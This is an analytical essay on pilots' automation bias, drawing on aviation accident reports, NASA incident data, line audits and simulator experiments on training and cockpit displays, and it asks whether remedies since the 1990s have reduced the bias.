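In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots struggled against the automation. Boeing's MCAS software moved the tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, and it used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before he gave the controls to the first officer, who could not keep control of the aircraft.

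Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed and could not have relied on it in any useful sense. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They landed safely after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them decide to cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how to stop MCAS, an automated flight control system, from wrongly pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer, as instructed, but then could not turn the wheel that moves it by hand, apparently because the aircraft was flying so fast. They seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

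One part of the Ethiopian accident does concern monitoring. The engines stayed at takeoff power because the same bad sensor data kept the autothrottle from reducing it, and the crew did not reduce it themselves. The NTSB argued that Ethiopia's final report in 2022 should have covered in more detail how the crew handled the speed and the controls. This criticism is reasonable, but the main cause was a design that let one faulty sensor overpower the pilots, not reliance on automation. Better checking by the crew could at most have made up for that flaw. The 737 at Amsterdam had a similar weakness, since its autothrottle also acted on a single faulty sensor.

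### What accident reports can show

Investigators know how the flight ended, which makes mistakes easier to see. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) describe hindsight bias as the tendency to define errors by their consequences. If one crew lands safely through shifting winds, and the next makes the same decision with the same information and crashes, people will call only the second decision an error.

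*Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches in which about 1 percent of the aircraft came in too high or too fast and landed without ever meeting the rules for a stable approach. About 160 crews therefore continued when they should have broken off. The Turkish crew also continued an approach they should have abandoned, but they had a faulty altimeter as well. Dutch pilots surveyed for *Automation surprise* (2017) reported about three automation surprises a year each, rarely with serious consequences.

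Accidents also have several causes, and people can choose which to emphasise. Dismukes describes an airliner that hit trees near Bradley airport in Connecticut in 1995, 310 feet below the lowest height permitted at that point. Its altimeter was wrong by 170 feet, partly because the crew had set it slightly wrong and partly because the approach controller had not passed on a change in air pressure. The tower could not supply the update either, because it had closed after a window broke. The autopilot's altitude-hold function could also let the aircraft sink by up to 130 feet in turbulence. Together, these errors could explain 300 of the 310 feet. The accident could be classed equally well as an automation accident, because of the autopilot, or as an air traffic control failure.

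Investigators with different interests can classify the same accident differently, even when the facts are clear. In 2008 an MD-82 crashed on takeoff from Madrid with its flaps in the wrong position, and the warning horn did not sound. The same had happened at Detroit and Dallas in the 1980s. Someone studying automation bias might suspect an omission error, but Dismukes classes such cases as failures to remember an intended task, which often follow an interruption.

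Better recording would settle some of these questions. Investigators at Cali could not tell which pilot had typed R because the flight recorder did not store entries to the flight management system. They asked the US regulator to consider requiring that these entries be recorded.

The larger limitation is that accident reports leave out the flights that ended well. Suppose the crew failed to check a computer entry in 10 of 20 accidents. If crews also leave half of such entries unchecked on safe flights, the lapse is no more common before accidents than on safe flights. If they leave only 5 percent unchecked on safe flights, the odds of an unchecked entry are 19 times as high before an accident. The accident reports would be the same in both cases.

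Accident reports also don't show how often relying on a computer prevented an accident. When a crew obeys a ground proximity alarm and climbs away from a mountain, there is no accident to investigate. The Überlingen report is unusual because it shows what can happen when a crew does not follow correct automated advice.

Orasanu and Martin drew their list of decision errors from US accident reports, and acknowledged that they could not say whether crews make the same errors on flights that end safely. They suggested looking for those errors in the confidential incident reports that pilots send to NASA.

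## How common is the problem in everyday airline flying?

Nobody knows how often airline pilots show automation bias, but skipped checks appear to be common and usually harmless. The best evidence comes from trained observers who watched crews on thousands of ordinary flights. Incident and accident reports are more useful for learning how reliance on a computer goes wrong than how often.

### Voluntary reports

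NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA, the US regulator. Pilots, controllers and others describe an incident in their own words, and NASA removes their names before adding the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

These reports can explain what a pilot intended and why, which a flight recorder can't capture. But pilots write them from memory and are not trained observers, as the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) points out. The working group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and researchers, also warned that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how often it happens.

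Suppose one mistake happens 1,000 times a year and pilots report 10 percent of cases, while another happens 10,000 times and they report 0.5 percent. The database will hold 100 reports of the first and 50 of the second, so the rarer mistake will look twice as common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but they are probably low for omission errors, because a pilot who never notices that the computer missed something can't report it.

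The working group read 734 ASRS reports from 2001 to 2007 that concerned control of the flight path. In almost 60 percent of them, the aircraft had strayed to one side of its route. A monthly plot of these cases showed a peak beginning in late 2005, around the time that Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new computer-flown departure routes. The reports declined at about the time the airports withdrew the routes. The reporting system was good at revealing a new local problem, but that problem also inflated the overall percentage.

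In 1994, Mosier and colleagues used ASRS reports to study overreliance on automation. They found a probable lapse of vigilance, mostly in cruise, in 77 percent of the incidents where they suspected overreliance. That percentage covers only the suspected incidents, so it doesn't show how common overreliance is among all incidents or flights. The finding may also be partly circular, since an analyst may suspect overreliance because the pilots failed to notice something. Cruise takes up most of a long flight, so we would expect many of the lapses then even if pilots were equally attentive throughout.

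In *Flight Deck Automation Issues* (1999), Funk and colleagues looked beyond incident reports. They collected the problems people had attributed to cockpit automation and ranked them by strength of evidence, which helped separate documented problems from mere complaints. But a problem can rank high because researchers have studied it heavily, so a high rank doesn't mean pilots meet it often. The 2013 group drew on this work when it chose its categories, which included both too much and too little confidence in automation.

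### The 1996 review

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team from its own staff, NASA and the European aviation authorities, with advisers from three American universities. The team studied airliners made by Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It read accident reports, ASRS reports and research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

The team found similar weaknesses across manufacturers and heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft it covered. Pilots lost track of which mode the automation was in, or of their height and speed, and often asked "What is it doing now?" The team also found, as the aviation journalist Learmount noted, that pilots disagreed about whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations. A pilot who leaves it on may therefore do so because they are unsure what else to do, rather than because they especially trust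 the computer. The 1996 report also raised concerns about programming the flight management system (FMS) and about manual flying skills.

The review mainly catalogued weaknesses and did not estimate how often pilots relied too much on automation. Its best-known statistic is that crew error was cited as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents. Crew error covers far more than problems with automation, and the team wanted investigators to examine the causes of those errors. The review also acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. It made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament.

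### What the 2013 group found in accident reports

The PARC/CAST working group set out to update the 1996 review with more data. Besides the ASRS reports, it examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, all with final reports available by July 2009. It also interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation, and obtained observers' data from 9,155 ordinary flights.

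Small teams read each accident and incident report and had to agree on which problems it described. They relied on the original investigators' findings and did not reinvestigate. The table gives the approximate share of reports in which they found each problem.

| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | ASRS reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots overconfident in automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Pilots "out of the loop" and unprepared to take over | 54% | 50% | 12% |
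| Automation behaved unexpectedly | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots' understanding of automation inadequate | 34% | 30% | 5% |

The 27 percent figure for overconfidence is seven of the 26 accidents. The group selected accidents that involved control of the flight path, so they were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 48 percent. The group also counted complacency and uncritical use of automation as overconfidence, so the figure is not an estimate of automation bias.

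The differences between the columns partly reflect who wrote the reports. Investigators often concluded that pilots were out of the loop, which pilots may seldom say about themselves. A pilot who misunderstands a system may not realize it. Agencies also often chose to investigate the major incidents because something unusual had failed.

Some of the counts are uncertain too. The main text of the 2013 report lists errors in selecting an autopilot mode in 27 percent of accidents, which would again be seven, but an appendix says investigators identified only two. Those two may be types of error rather than accidents.

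### What observers saw on ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and records what the crew do, including mistakes that cause no harm. Researchers therefore know how many flights the data cover, which they don't with ASRS. The PARC/CAST working group analysed a sample of more than 2,200 flights in detail. Observers rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal on about 3 percent of flights before departure, 10 percent during takeoff and climb, and 12 percent during descent and landing. A separate sample of 1,757 flights gave almost the same figures.

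These ratings come closest to showing how often automation bias occurs in everyday flying, but they also count crews who chose the wrong autopilot mode or didn't know how to use a function. Lack of knowledge was a factor in nearly 40 percent of the poor ratings during descent and landing.

In the wider LOSA records, 63 percent of errors in using automation led to no further error and did not put the aircraft in an unsafe or unintended state. Crews noticed and dealt with 52 percent of the errors before they could have either effect.

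Only 8 percent of these errors occurred in cruise, compared with 47 percent during descent, arrival and landing. Mosier found that lapses of vigilance happened mostly in cruise, but the two studies counted different things. Crews make most of their entries and mode changes near the ground, so they have more chances to make errors there. An observer can see a wrong entry but can't easily see a pilot's attention drift during a quiet hour, when there may be nothing for the pilot to miss. An observer's presence may also make pilots more attentive.

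Investigators found failures to cross-check entries or settings in almost 60 percent of the 26 accidents, more than twice the share on flights observed in the LOSA data. If the figures were 58 and 28 percent, the odds of such a failure would be about three and a half times as high for an accident flight. The real difference may be smaller, because investigators know that something went wrong and look for missed checks. Crews also probably check more carefully when someone is watching them.

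Crews often failed to cross-check on flights that ended safely. Observers rated some crews' work before departure "outstanding", although their notes described little more than crews following the required procedures. This worried the group because it suggested that observers had come to see incomplete compliance as normal.

### Data entry and manual flying

About 60 percent of the ASRS reports involved an error in using the FMS computer. Some crews loaded the wrong departure route, and others failed to update the runway after a change. Crews have many opportunities to make such errors, because only about one flight in ten follows the route originally entered. Controllers change the rest along the way, often to give the crew a shortcut.

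As at Cali, failing to check a wrong entry is closer to automation bias than making the entry is. In almost all the cases of this kind that the PARC/CAST working group studied, the crew had not verified that the entry matched their clearance, and the pilots had not checked each other's work.

Pilots learn from experience that these checks rarely find anything. The data stored in the FMS is usually right, and the observers seldom saw a skipped check affect the flight path. One airline called the resulting attitude a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots out of it. The group compared checks to seat belts, which people regret not wearing only after a crash. Moray and Inagaki's argument that reliable systems need only rare checks applies here, but over millions of flights some of the skipped checks will matter.

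The evidence on manual flying is harder to interpret. Over 60 percent of the accidents involved a manual handling error, such as recovering incorrectly from a stall or failing to take control properly after the autopilot disconnected. Airlines and instructors told the group they feared pilots' skills were fading, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines don't usually collect data on those skills. The group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly in abnormal situations. This difference is consistent with fading skills, but comparing two groups of pilots doesn't show that either group's skills declined.

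Observers also found that crews broke off only 3 percent of approaches in which the aircraft was not properly stabilised. In 98 percent of the approaches they did break off, crews exceeded some limit during the climb away, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots rarely fly this manoeuvre and have a lot to do during it, so the errors may reflect lack of practice, difficulty or both.

Some pilots said they left the automation in control because they lacked confidence in their own flying. Telling them to trust the automation less would not help much, because they rely on it more out of self-doubt than trust.

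### Why falling accident rates don't settle the question

Airline flying became much safer over the same period. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and the industry, set out in 1998 to cut the country's airline fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007, and reported a cut of 83 percent. Fatality rates can change sharply from year to year because one crash can kill hundreds of people, but in 2013 the PARC/CAST working group also described the commercial accident rate as the lowest it had ever been.

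This doesn't show that automation bias is harmless. Suppose engineers make a computer give bad advice a tenth as often, and crews come to trust it so much that they are twice as likely to follow the bad advice it still gives. Commission errors would fall by 80 percent even though the crews had become more biased.

The fall in accidents doesn't show that the remedies for automation bias worked, either, because other things changed too. Airlines replaced older aircraft with ones that had more reliable engines and better flight controls. They also added collision warnings and improved terrain alarms, while regulators introduced safer approach procedures. Training and air traffic procedures changed as well. Some of these changes can prevent accidents without reducing automation bias. For example, a terrain alarm can save a crew who accepted a wrong FMS route without making other crews more likely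 to check their routes.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the better record of highly automated aircraft how much of the improvement came from automation. The group credits automated systems with a significant part of it, which is plausible, but those aircraft were also newer in other ways.

The share of accidents that involve overreliance on automation can exaggerate the problem, because it can rise even when the number of such accidents does not. If two accidents in ten involve overreliance, and other safety measures cut the remaining eight to two, the share rises from 20 to 50 percent.

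To find out whether a remedy worked, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. Skitka's experiment with 144 students made this comparison for training.

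## Did changes in pilot training reduce it?

Some training has reduced automation bias in experiments with students, but the most direct test on airline pilots found no benefit. Students followed wrong advice less often after researchers explained the bias to them, and they checked an aid more if it had failed during practice. Airlines and regulators have changed pilot training a lot since the 1990s, but they mostly have not tested whether the changes affect how pilots treat a computer's advice.

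### Stepping down a level

In 1996, the year after the Cali crash, American Airlines asked one of its captains, Warren Vanderburgh, to deal with accidents, incidents and rule violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. According to Air Facts Journal's *Stepping down in automation* (2020), his group attributed 68 percent of the cases it analysed to mismanaged automation. In April 1997 he gave the airline's pilots a lecture that pilots still watch on video. It was called "Children of the Magenta Line", after the line that shows the programmed route on a cockpit display.

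Vanderburgh described three levels of automation. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, the pilot gives the autopilot or flight director short-term instructions, such as a heading or a rate of descent. At the highest, the flight management system (FMS) steers the aircraft along a stored route, perhaps for hours. He advised pilots to step down a level when the automation adds to their workload.

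If a controller changes the route while the flight management system is managing a descent, Air Facts Journal recommends that the crew select a rate of descent, and a heading if necessary, before reprogramming the system. If they start by typing in the new route, the aircraft may do something they don't want in the meantime. If another aircraft is dangerously close, the pilot should go straight to flying by hand.

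This advice fits the Cali accident well, because the crew kept working on the FMS when they no longer knew where they were. It gives pilots a simple default when they have little attention to spare for deciding whether one more key press will fix the problem. But the Cali crew had probably studied the similar crash near Kathmandu, and knowing about the danger may not have been enough to keep them from making a similar mistake.

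Stepping down also does little about wrong advice when nothing seems wrong. The Emirates crew at Melbourne had no trouble with their laptop, which promptly produced the takeoff speeds they used.

We can't tell from the 68 percent figure how much the lecture could have helped. Mismanaged automation covers far more than automation bias, and the figure isn't compared with one for flights that went well. The article also doesn't describe any comparison between pilots who took the class and similar pilots who did not.

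The FAA has since moved away from part of Vanderburgh's scheme. In its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), it points out that pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off separately, so the combinations don't fit neatly into ranked levels. It advises airlines not to define levels rigidly, except for everything on and everything off. This distinction mattered in the Amsterdam accident, where the captain took over the controls but left the autothrottle, which was causing the trouble, connected.

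### The monitoring pilot

On a two-pilot airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors, and they can swap roles during the flight. US rules require airlines to define the monitoring pilot's duties and train crews in them. The non-binding 2022 circular describes how an airline might do this. The monitoring pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and speaks up about any difference. If the flying pilot doesn't correct it, the monitoring pilot suggests a remedy and, if necessary, takes control. Some airlines set a limit of two unanswered challenges.

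The FAA also wants pilots to make "reasonableness checks", asking whether a computer's output makes sense given what else they know. Airlines can teach rules of thumb so that a pilot has a rough figure in mind before accepting the computer's. According to an airline industry document on FMS entries cited in the circular, pilots failed to notice 44 percent of a sample of errors.

A rough estimate helps only if it is specific to the flight. The wrong weight on the Emirates laptop looked normal to the pilots because they had recently taken off at a wide range of weights. To catch the error, they would have needed an estimate based on that night's fuel and passengers, rather than a general sense of what an Airbus A340 can weigh.

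A second pilot may add less protection than expected. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs did no better than students working alone. Participants missed about 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people's lapses were independent at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time.

That result is a poor test of the monitoring role as airlines now define it, because the second student was also doing multiplication problems. But a monitoring pilot has other work too. At Melbourne, the first officer was on the radio when the captain should have been comparing the two weights aloud with him. Two pilots who look at the same display with the same expectations are also likely to make the same mistake.

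Removing competing tasks may therefore help more than telling the second pilot to be vigilant. The FAA describes an airline that required crews to make a passenger announcement as they climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, when controllers were likely to give them new radio frequencies and altitudes. The airline dropped the announcement after noticing that it distracted one pilot at a bad time. This is consistent with the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people whose only task was monitoring caught nearly every failure.

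### Explaining the bias

Skitka used the same 144 students to compare three kinds of instruction. She told one group that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, but she explained to them that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to prevent both. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation.

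The aid gave each student or pair six wrong recommendations. The table shows how many they followed on average.

| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check the aid, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 (43%) |

Explaining the bias to students cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Students who received the explanation still followed more than two of every six wrong recommendations, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right. The order to check had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. The prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect recommendations, so it didn't help students tell them apart.

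The statistical evidence is weaker than Skitka reports. She gives an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80, but the averages and standard deviations in her report imply a value of only about 3.8. Differences this large would still arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But the true benefit of the explanation over ordinary training could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 errors. Skitka also reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the order to check, but the gap between her averages for those two groups could easily be due to chance.

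Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, according to both the NASA report and the published paper, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000). A conference abstract on the experiment gives the impression that omission errors fell. The difference is probably because a recommendation prompts people to remember the lesson. When the aid gives no recommendation, nothing reminds them, and they have to keep scanning the gauges while doing everything else.

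It is also unclear whether the trained students became better at judging the aid or just more suspicious of it. Skitka compared the groups' omission and commission errors. To show better judgment, she would also have had to show that the trained students kept following the aid's correct recommendations.

In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues tested the explanation and the prompt on 48 airline pilots. Neither reduced the bias, and pilots in two-person crews still showed it. Skitka's report mentions a companion NASA simulation that had only two-pilot crews, with no equivalent group flying alone. If this is the same study, it provides weaker evidence about crews than about training.

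Pilots may have gained less than students because they already knew what the training taught. In the 1998 experiment, the pilots who shut down an engine after the false fire alert knew the right rule but either didn't apply it or thought they had, so it isn't clear that explaining the rule again would help.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is right if "prevented" means eliminated, and the pilot study supports a pessimistic view. But the student result suggests instruction can reduce one of the two errors, at least for an hour or so after the lesson.

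### Practising with an aid that fails

Seeing a computer fail may affect people more than being warned that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in a 2008 paper, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, with 24 engineering students and the simulated spacecraft life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used in their later work. The automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults.

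All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, it then failed to report two of the ten faults for half of them and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last one.

Among students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen it miss faults during practice. The second group had also checked the system more often when no alarm was showing, taking about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. The groups were very small, and the percentages apparently represent eight of ten students and two of 11, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

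The students who had received only the warning learned quickly after the aid first missed a fault. When it missed another later in the test, 22 percent of them overlooked the fault, almost the same share as in the other group. Experiencing one real failure had taught them about as much as the training. In an airliner, the first failure may be fatal, which is a good reason for pilots to experience it in a simulator.

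But students who had experienced missed alarms were no better than the rest at catching the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four percent of all the students followed it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system any more often when the aid was silent.

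This is reasonable, since a device can be good at one job and bad at another, but it makes training harder. On this evidence, a simulator session with a false fire warning might make pilots warier of fire warnings without making them look for faults that the alerting system has failed to report. An airline would have to include both false warnings and missed faults in its training, probably for each important system.

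Regulators have encouraged something close to this. The FAA recommends that training on automated systems reflect actual events and include failures of the sensors that feed those systems. EASA, the European regulator, promotes "evidence-based training", in which airlines use accident, incident and flight data to decide what pilots should practise. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) tells operators to tailor their programmes this way.

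Training built on recorded incidents has an advantage over a fixed list of exercises because it can include errors that the airline's own crews are making. For example, it could have added the missed cross-checks of takeoff figures to simulator sessions. But the data may not include omissions that nobody noticed or skipped checks that did no harm, so airlines can use them to decide what to teach but not to judge whether the training worked.

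Simulated failures also have to come as a surprise, because pilots enter a simulator expecting something to break, whereas on an ordinary flight they expect the computer to be right. The FAA notes that many required exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure a pilot's underlying skill outside them. Catching a planted error in the simulator shows that a crew can check the computer, but not that it will still do so six months later, after hundreds of correct outputs, and Bahner and colleagues' test lasted only 100 minutes.

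### Making people answer for their decisions

People might check more carefully if they expected to have to justify their actions. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that students did so when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, and that they made fewer automation-related errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias in a simulated cockpit.

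In the 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this afterwards, by comparing them with pilots who didn't feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case making a careless pilot feel responsible might change nothing.

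Airline pilots already risk losing their licences and possibly their lives if they make a mistake, so an experimenter probably can't make them much more accountable. For students earning course credit, having to explain themselves may be the only real consequence of a mistake.

It also matters what pilots are held accountable for. Many airlines analyse recorded flight data and flag flights that depart from set limits. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear being flagged. Holding pilots accountable for precision can push them towards relying on automation, because the autopilot usually flies more precisely than they do. An airline that wanted crews to check more would have to look at whether they checked, which is much harder to see in recorded flight data.

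### Do pilots need more practice at flying by hand?

Much of the regulators' effort has gone into manual flying. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a notice to airlines, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. A second notice, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), followed an expansion of compulsory training. Pilots now had to practise flying by hand at low speed, coping without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from stalls and bounced landings, and flying instrument departures and arrivals.

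The 2017 notice also recommended that pilots sometimes hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the entire flight, when conditions allow. The FAA advised airlines against blanket bans on manual flying and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, that had no scientific evidence behind them. The 2022 circular repeats most of this advice.

EASA is more cautious. In June 2025 it again encouraged airlines to provide manual flying practice, in simulators and where feasible on ordinary flights, but called on them to assess the conditions carefully first. Its recommendations are not mandatory. It said European airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation at all times except takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

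We know little about how far the advice has changed what pilots do. In 2020 the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed a survey of how airlines had responded to the agency's 2017 notice. The FAA described this as the only such data collection and did not plan to release the responses directly to the public. The survey that Halldale reported in December 2025 covered only 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers) and questioned managers. About 30 percent admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. Some respondents said that many airlines still discouraged or prohibited hand flying on passenger flights.

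Direct measurements of pilots' skill are more useful than managers' impressions. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports a test of 30 US airline pilots in an advanced simulator. They flew a takeoff, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, an abandoned landing and an engine failure during takeoff. They had no briefing on the manoeuvres and no autothrottle, flight director or moving map. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline licence.

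The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for the takeoff to less than 2.4 for the holding pattern (repeated loops around a fixed point). Yet all 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and an abandoned landing on basic instruments alone.

Gillen concludes that skills may decline when pilots don't use them. The test can't establish a decline, because nobody had graded the same pilots years earlier. It does show that they were below standard when tested and overestimated their abilities. Eighty percent strongly agreed that they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet. Perhaps they did so with the flight director on, but this practice had apparently not kept them up to standard at flying without the flight director.

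*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), a NASA study that the FAA lists as guidance for airlines, looked separately at pilots' physical and mental skills. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

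The two studies don't entirely agree, since Gillen's pilots fell short even on the takeoff. But they did worst on the holding pattern, where a pilot without a map has to picture the aircraft's position, and that fits Casner and colleagues' finding. I would not expect a closer match from samples of 30 and 16 pilots graded in different ways.

Practising manual flying is worthwhile because pilots have to take over when the automation disconnects, but it doesn't by itself teach them to doubt a computer's advice. The Emirates first officer was flying by hand when he tried to lift off at Melbourne, using speeds from the laptop. A pilot can also steer by hand while following the flight director, and so carry out the computer's commands without questioning them. A pilot commenting on the Air Facts Journal article raised this objection to its advice and argued that pilots should practise with the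 flight director and autothrottle off.

Practice might still reduce reliance indirectly, by helping pilots who leave the automation on because they lack confidence in their own flying. It would do less for confident pilots who assume the computer is right.

The mental side of manual flying looks more promising. A pilot who has roughly estimated where the aircraft should be or how much fuel should remain can compare that estimate with the computer's answer, as a reasonableness check requires. But neither Gillen nor Casner and colleagues gave pilots wrong advice to see whether the more skilful ones caught it. A useful experiment would train one group to control the aircraft by hand and another to estimate position, fuel and speed before looking at the computer, then show both groups the same computer errors.

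## Did changes in cockpit design reduce it?

In simulators, better displays have reduced the harm from wrong advice. The clearest success was a display that showed pilots how confident the computer was at that moment. Airliners have gained many other safeguards since the 1990s, including terrain maps and automatic checks on takeoff figures. These have probably prevented accidents, but there is little evidence on whether they made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice.

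### Status and command displays

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the remedies are nearly opposite, so using the wrong one makes the stall worse. If the wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. The tail normally pushes down to balance the aircraft, so if it stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps.

Pilots often have little information about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93 percent of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But they can't see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wings. An autopilot can also hide the ice's effects by correcting for them. Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would use a neural network to estimate from the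 aircraft's behaviour how badly ice was affecting it.

As part of that project, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of presenting the system's output. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. Pilots could also feel the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, because the simulator reproduced it.

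Pilots without an aid stalled 30 percent of the time. Accurate information from the aid cut this to about 18 percent, but inaccurate information raised it to about 89 percent. The harm was greater with command displays and when the icing was unfamiliar.

We can use these figures to estimate how reliable the aid would have to be to do more good than harm. If it is right on a share *r* of approaches, pilots who have it will stall

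18.1 × *r* + 88.9 × (1 − *r*)

percent of the time. This equals the unaided 30 percent when *r* is about 0.83. At the experiment's 70 percent, it comes to about 39 percent, so on these figures the pilots would have been safer with no aid at all. The estimate assumes that the approaches with wrong information were no harder than the rest.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, describing the same experiment, thought a command display might be better in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot has to act at once. They thought a status display might be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. Their advice is more useful because no aid is perfect and a pilot may not have time to turn a diagnosis into an action.

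The difference between the two displays is also less certain than the harm from wrong information. It comes from groups of nine pilots, and a later experiment on the same kind of aid did not reproduce it.

### Showing how sure the computer is

That later experiment, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested a different remedy. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half the pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own output.

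Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The display gave them a reason to treat one piece of advice differently from the next, unlike an overall reliability figure or the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment.

To see how much this could matter, suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time on half of all approaches and 45 percent on the other half, which averages 70 percent. At the stall rates above, pilots who always follow it would stall about 39 percent of the time, more often than with no aid. Pilots who follow it only when it is 95 percent reliable, and otherwise fly as if they had no aid, would stall about 26 percent of the time, slightly less often than with no aid, even though the aid is no more accurate.

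Displaying the computer's confidence works only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a brittle system can fail without any drop in confidence. The flight planner in the 1994 experiment treated the weather forecast as certain, so a confidence display based on its calculations would have made the poor route to San Antonio look safe.

Spain (2009) gave 115 people an imperfect aid for finding military targets in simulated radar images, and found that the confidence figure it displayed affected both their trust in the aid and whether they followed its advice. A misleading figure could therefore lead to more commission errors.

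Confidence displays also do little for a pilot who isn't looking at them. Because pilots already have a lot to look at, Bragg and colleagues tested vibrating signals with 24 pilots and considered the results promising. These signals could help pilots notice an alert, but they can't prevent the omission errors that occur when the computer detects nothing.

### What newer airliners let pilots check

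Most design changes in real aircraft followed accidents or complaints rather than experiments like these. They give pilots different things to compare.

| Change | What a pilot can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain map and predictive warning | The route ahead against the height of the ground | The aircraft's position or the terrain data may be wrong |
| Clearer autopilot displays | The selected mode against the intended one | The pilot may not look, or may not understand the mode |
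| Automatic checks on takeoff figures | Speeds and engine power against the aircraft's weight and the runway | The same wrong weight may be in every computer |

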